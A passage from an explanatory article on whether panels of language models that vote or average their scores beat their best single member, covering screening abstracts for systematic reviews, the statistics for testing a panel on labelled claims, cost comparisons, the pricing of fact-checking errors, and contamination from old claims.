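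The best result for voting comes from systematic reviews, in which researchers read thousands of abstracts to find the relevant studies. In *Large language model-based multiagent collaboration for abstract screening toward automated systematic reviews*, Akinseloyin, Jiang and Palade (2026) had GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash assess 66,622 documents from 28 reviews. They scored each method on how close to the top of a ranking it placed the relevant studies, with 1 being perfect. Combining the models raised the score from 0.395 for the best single model to 0.462 on reviews of treatments, and from 0.271 to 0.341 on reviews of diagnostic tests.

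Akinseloyin and colleagues call their method majority voting, but it averages the models' scores instead of counting their verdicts. Averaging can correct a score that is slightly too high or too low, which is probably easier than correcting a wrong yes-or-no verdict. The scores may also have been unusually noisy, because they came from a separate model that rated how positive each written answer sounded.

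The method cost less than one-fourteenth as much as having a stronger model review the three answers. But it cost about four times as much as using GPT-4o mini alone and over eight times as much as using Gemini alone.

These results differ partly because of how close the models were in strength and how often they made the same mistakes. The legal panel had very unequal members that often made the same mistakes. In the abstract-screening panel, two of the three models were about equally good, and the rank correlations between the models' scores were only about 0.5. Haiku was clearly the weakest of the three on its own but was still useful, since GPT-4o mini and Haiku together ranked studies for reviews of treatments about as well as all three models did.

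Choosing models of similar accuracy does not guarantee that voting will help either. In *SLMJury*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) had small models judge whether answers to exam-style questions were correct. The five best judges were within about 1.5 points of one another, but voting among three of them added only 0.06 points to an accuracy of about 89%. Voting presumably corrected few errors because the judges tended to make the same ones.

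### Testing a panel on one's own claims

A fairly small set of labelled claims can show whether a panel has a large advantage:

1. Take a random sample of the claims that the system will have to judge, and have people label them. Split the sample into two halves, keeping all claims about the same rumour together.
2. Use the first half to choose the best member, the panel, the combining rule and any thresholds. Then fix these choices.
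3. Run every voter on the second half and record which ones are wrong on each claim.
4. Count the *repairs*, which are claims that the panel gets right and the best member gets wrong. Then count the *damages*, which are claims that the best member gets right and the panel gets wrong.
5. Count the claims on which every voter is wrong. Their share of the second half is the all-wrong rate, β.

The panel's gain is the number of errors it corrects minus the number it introduces, divided by the number of claims. Using separate halves of the data prevents the kind of selection that inflated the results of Zhan and colleagues' trio. The best member should also get its own tuned threshold, so that the panel does not win just because it was tuned more carefully. This procedure measures the panel's benefit, whereas RAIM's built-in test tries to predict it from the models' outputs.

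Suppose someone labels 400 claims and scores the systems on 200 of them. The panel's best member gets 170 right, or 85%. The panel corrects 8 of that member's errors but gets 6 claims wrong that the member got right, so it gets 172 right, a gain of one percentage point.

Such a small gain could easily be luck, since its 95% interval runs from a loss of about 2.7 points to a gain of 4.7. If the panel and its best member continued to differ on 7% of claims, an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of one point would require about 5,500 claims, while a gain of five points would require only about 220. A sample of 200 is therefore enough to identify a panel that is much better than its best member, but not one that is only slightly better.

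### How much could any vote gain?

Suppose that all the voters are wrong on the same 16 of the 200 claims, so β is 8%. The best member makes 30 errors. A rule that picks one of the voters' verdicts could correct at most 14 of them, a gain of 7 percentage points, because no voter is right on the other 16.

The panel in this example repairs 8 of the 14 errors it could repair, but it also turns 6 correct answers into wrong ones, which cancels most of the benefit. A better rule for combining the votes might help, since avoiding those 6 new errors alone would raise the gain from one point to four. If all the voters had been wrong on 28 of the 30 claims instead, the panel could repair at most two, and there would be little reason to look for a better rule.

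The true β could be higher or lower than the 8% in the sample. Chen allows for this with the Clopper–Pearson method, which gives exact confidence limits for a proportion. The lower limit is the value of β at which a sample of 200 would contain 16 or more all-wrong claims just 5% of the time:

Σ C(200, j) × βʲ × (1 − β)²⁰⁰⁻ʲ = 0.05

where the sum runs from j = 16 to 200. The solution is about 5.1%. With 95% confidence, then, no rule that picks one of the voters' verdicts can be more than 94.9% accurate, and none can beat a best member with 85% accuracy by more than 9.9 points.

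This calculation treats the best member's accuracy as known, but 85% is also an estimate. Chen suggests using a confidence limit for that figure too. It is simpler to apply the Clopper–Pearson method to the 14 claims that the best member missed and another voter got right, which gives an upper limit on the possible gain of just under 11 percentage points.

These limits can rule out a panel but can't show that one will work. A user who needs a 12-point gain to justify a panel's cost can stop here, without building a combiner. A high limit is much less informative. In one of Chen's tests, also with 200 questions and a best member at 85.0%, only six questions were missed by all 15 models. A perfect choice among their answers would have gained 12 points, but a method trained to choose the right model achieved none of that gain.

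### What else the money could buy

The panel also has to compete with other uses of the same money. One way to compare them is to divide the extra cost of each option by the number of extra correct answers it gives. The table does this for Nananukul and Kejriwal's medical questions, comparing Qwen with the cheaper DeepSeek V4 Flash, and each panel with Qwen:

| | Accuracy | Cost of 3,076 questions | Cost per extra correct answer |
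|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 86.8% | $0.84 | – |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 88.3% | $5.92 | $0.11 |
| Best panel of four, chosen with hindsight | 89.4% | about $18 | about $0.37 |
| All twelve models | 88.0% | $60.60 | no extra correct answers |

Someone using DeepSeek would do better to switch to Qwen before considering a panel. But even the twelve-model panel cost only two cents per question, which is very little if a wrong answer does serious harm. Akinseloyin and colleagues estimate that their three models cost at most about 1/186 as much as one human reviewer. A panel can therefore be worth several times the price of its best member if it reliably prevents harmful errors, but the twelve-model panel was not worth its price because on balance it prevented none.

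For fact-checking, the money may be better spent on improving the evidence than on a panel. In Yao and colleagues' test, search results added far more correct verdicts than voting did, although they also added some wrong ones.

Another option is to pay for a second opinion only on doubtful claims, as Nananukul and Kejriwal recommend. Chen tested a version of this in which the cheap model GPT-5-nano answered each question five times. If its answers disagreed too much, the question went to Claude Opus 4.8. This was 11.4 points more accurate than sending randomly chosen questions to Opus on the same budget. A misinformation detector should probably also check the claims that the cheap model accepts, since the model can give the same wrong answer every time.

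Models can also use extra calls to judge one another's reasoning. In Zhan and colleagues' study, each model scored all five written answers, and the system returned the one with the highest score. This method averaged 81.4% with all five models, compared with 75.4% for their vote and 77.7% for the best single model. It needs 30 calls per question instead of the vote's five, so a fair test would also compare it with a stronger model at the same total cost.

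### Pricing the two kinds of error

Accuracy counts a false accept and a false alarm (a true claim that the system rejects) equally, although the first can do far more harm. A user can set a price for each and compare systems by

total cost = running cost + a × false accepts + b × false alarms

where a and b are the prices of the two errors.

Suppose the best member's 30 errors in the example consist of 12 false accepts and 18 false alarms, and the panel's 28 errors consist of 17 false accepts and 11 false alarms. The panel is more accurate, but it passes five more false claims while raising seven fewer false alarms. Even if running it cost nothing extra, the panel would be better only if a false accept were less than 1.4 times as harmful as a false alarm. If a false accept is five times as harmful, and each false alarm counts as one unit of harm, the best member's errors total 78 units and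 the panel's total 96.

Using the same penalty for every false accept may still be too simple. *Fact-checking what matters* (2026) describes a method that fact-checkers in Europe, Africa and the Middle East have been trying out since 2024 to forecast how much harm a claim could do, both immediately and over time, and so decide which claims to check. The same forecasts could determine the penalty for each claim, so that accepting a false cancer cure counts for more than accepting a false story about a celebrity's holiday.

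Once the harm of each kind of error has been estimated, it should determine how much support a system requires before it passes a claim. In *Designing an Automated Fact-Checking Pipeline for Recent Claims*, Arya, Yenne and Kumar (2026) built RealTiCheck, a system that searches the web and combines verdicts from several pieces of evidence. They found that other thresholds often worked better than a simple majority of the evidence. When RealTiCheck required 75% of the evidence to support a claim, 88% of the claims it labelled as supported were correct, according to professional fact-checkers. A threshold of 25% gave a better balance between passing true claims and keeping out false ones, with an F1 of 0.83 for supported claims.

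### Why old claims can mislead

Models may have read the published verdicts on old claims during training, so these claims can be an unreliable test, though they are convenient because they are already labelled. Xu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *LiveFact*, warn that fixed test sets are vulnerable to this problem. *VeriTaS* (2026), which adds new claims every quarter, found that performance fell sharply on claims published after a model's training data ended.

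Nananukul and Kejriwal looked for signs that the models were already familiar with their medical questions by showing each model only the answer options and asking it to reconstruct the question. The best models could do this for about a quarter of the questions, and models were on average 7.4 points more accurate on the questions they could reconstruct. That gap may exaggerate the effect of memory, since easy questions may also be easier to reconstruct.

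Memorized verdicts can distort a comparison between a panel and its best member. The model that appears best may simply have memorized the most verdicts. If every model has memorized a verdict, they will all be right, which makes β look too low. The panel may also have few errors to correct on old claims, and so look less useful than it would be on new ones.

The available evidence also changes with time. A search for an old rumour may return a fact-check that gives the answer, while a search for a new one may return only copies of the rumour. When that happens, the voting models are more likely to share an error or to lack enough evidence for a verdict. A panel that does well on old rumours may therefore do poorly on new ones.

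RealTiCheck is unusual because Arya and colleagues tested it under these conditions. Over six days, seven professional fact-checkers judged 174 claims that were less than 24 hours old, using the evidence available at the time. The fact-checkers sometimes disagreed, so the correct labels were uncertain. On claims where they all agreed, RealTiCheck reached an F1 of 0.87 for supported claims.

RealTiCheck's score of 0.81 on older test sets isn't comparable with the scores of 0.83 and 0.87 on new claims, because it is a macro-F1 over all the labels, while they cover only supported claims. Measuring the effect of a claim's age would require using the same measure on old and new claims with a similar mix of labels.

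Someone testing a panel should therefore collect new claims and save the search results on the day each claim appears. Every voter can then read the same evidence, and people can correct the labels later if better evidence emerges. At the pace of Arya and colleagues' study, seven professionals would need about two weeks to label 400 claims.
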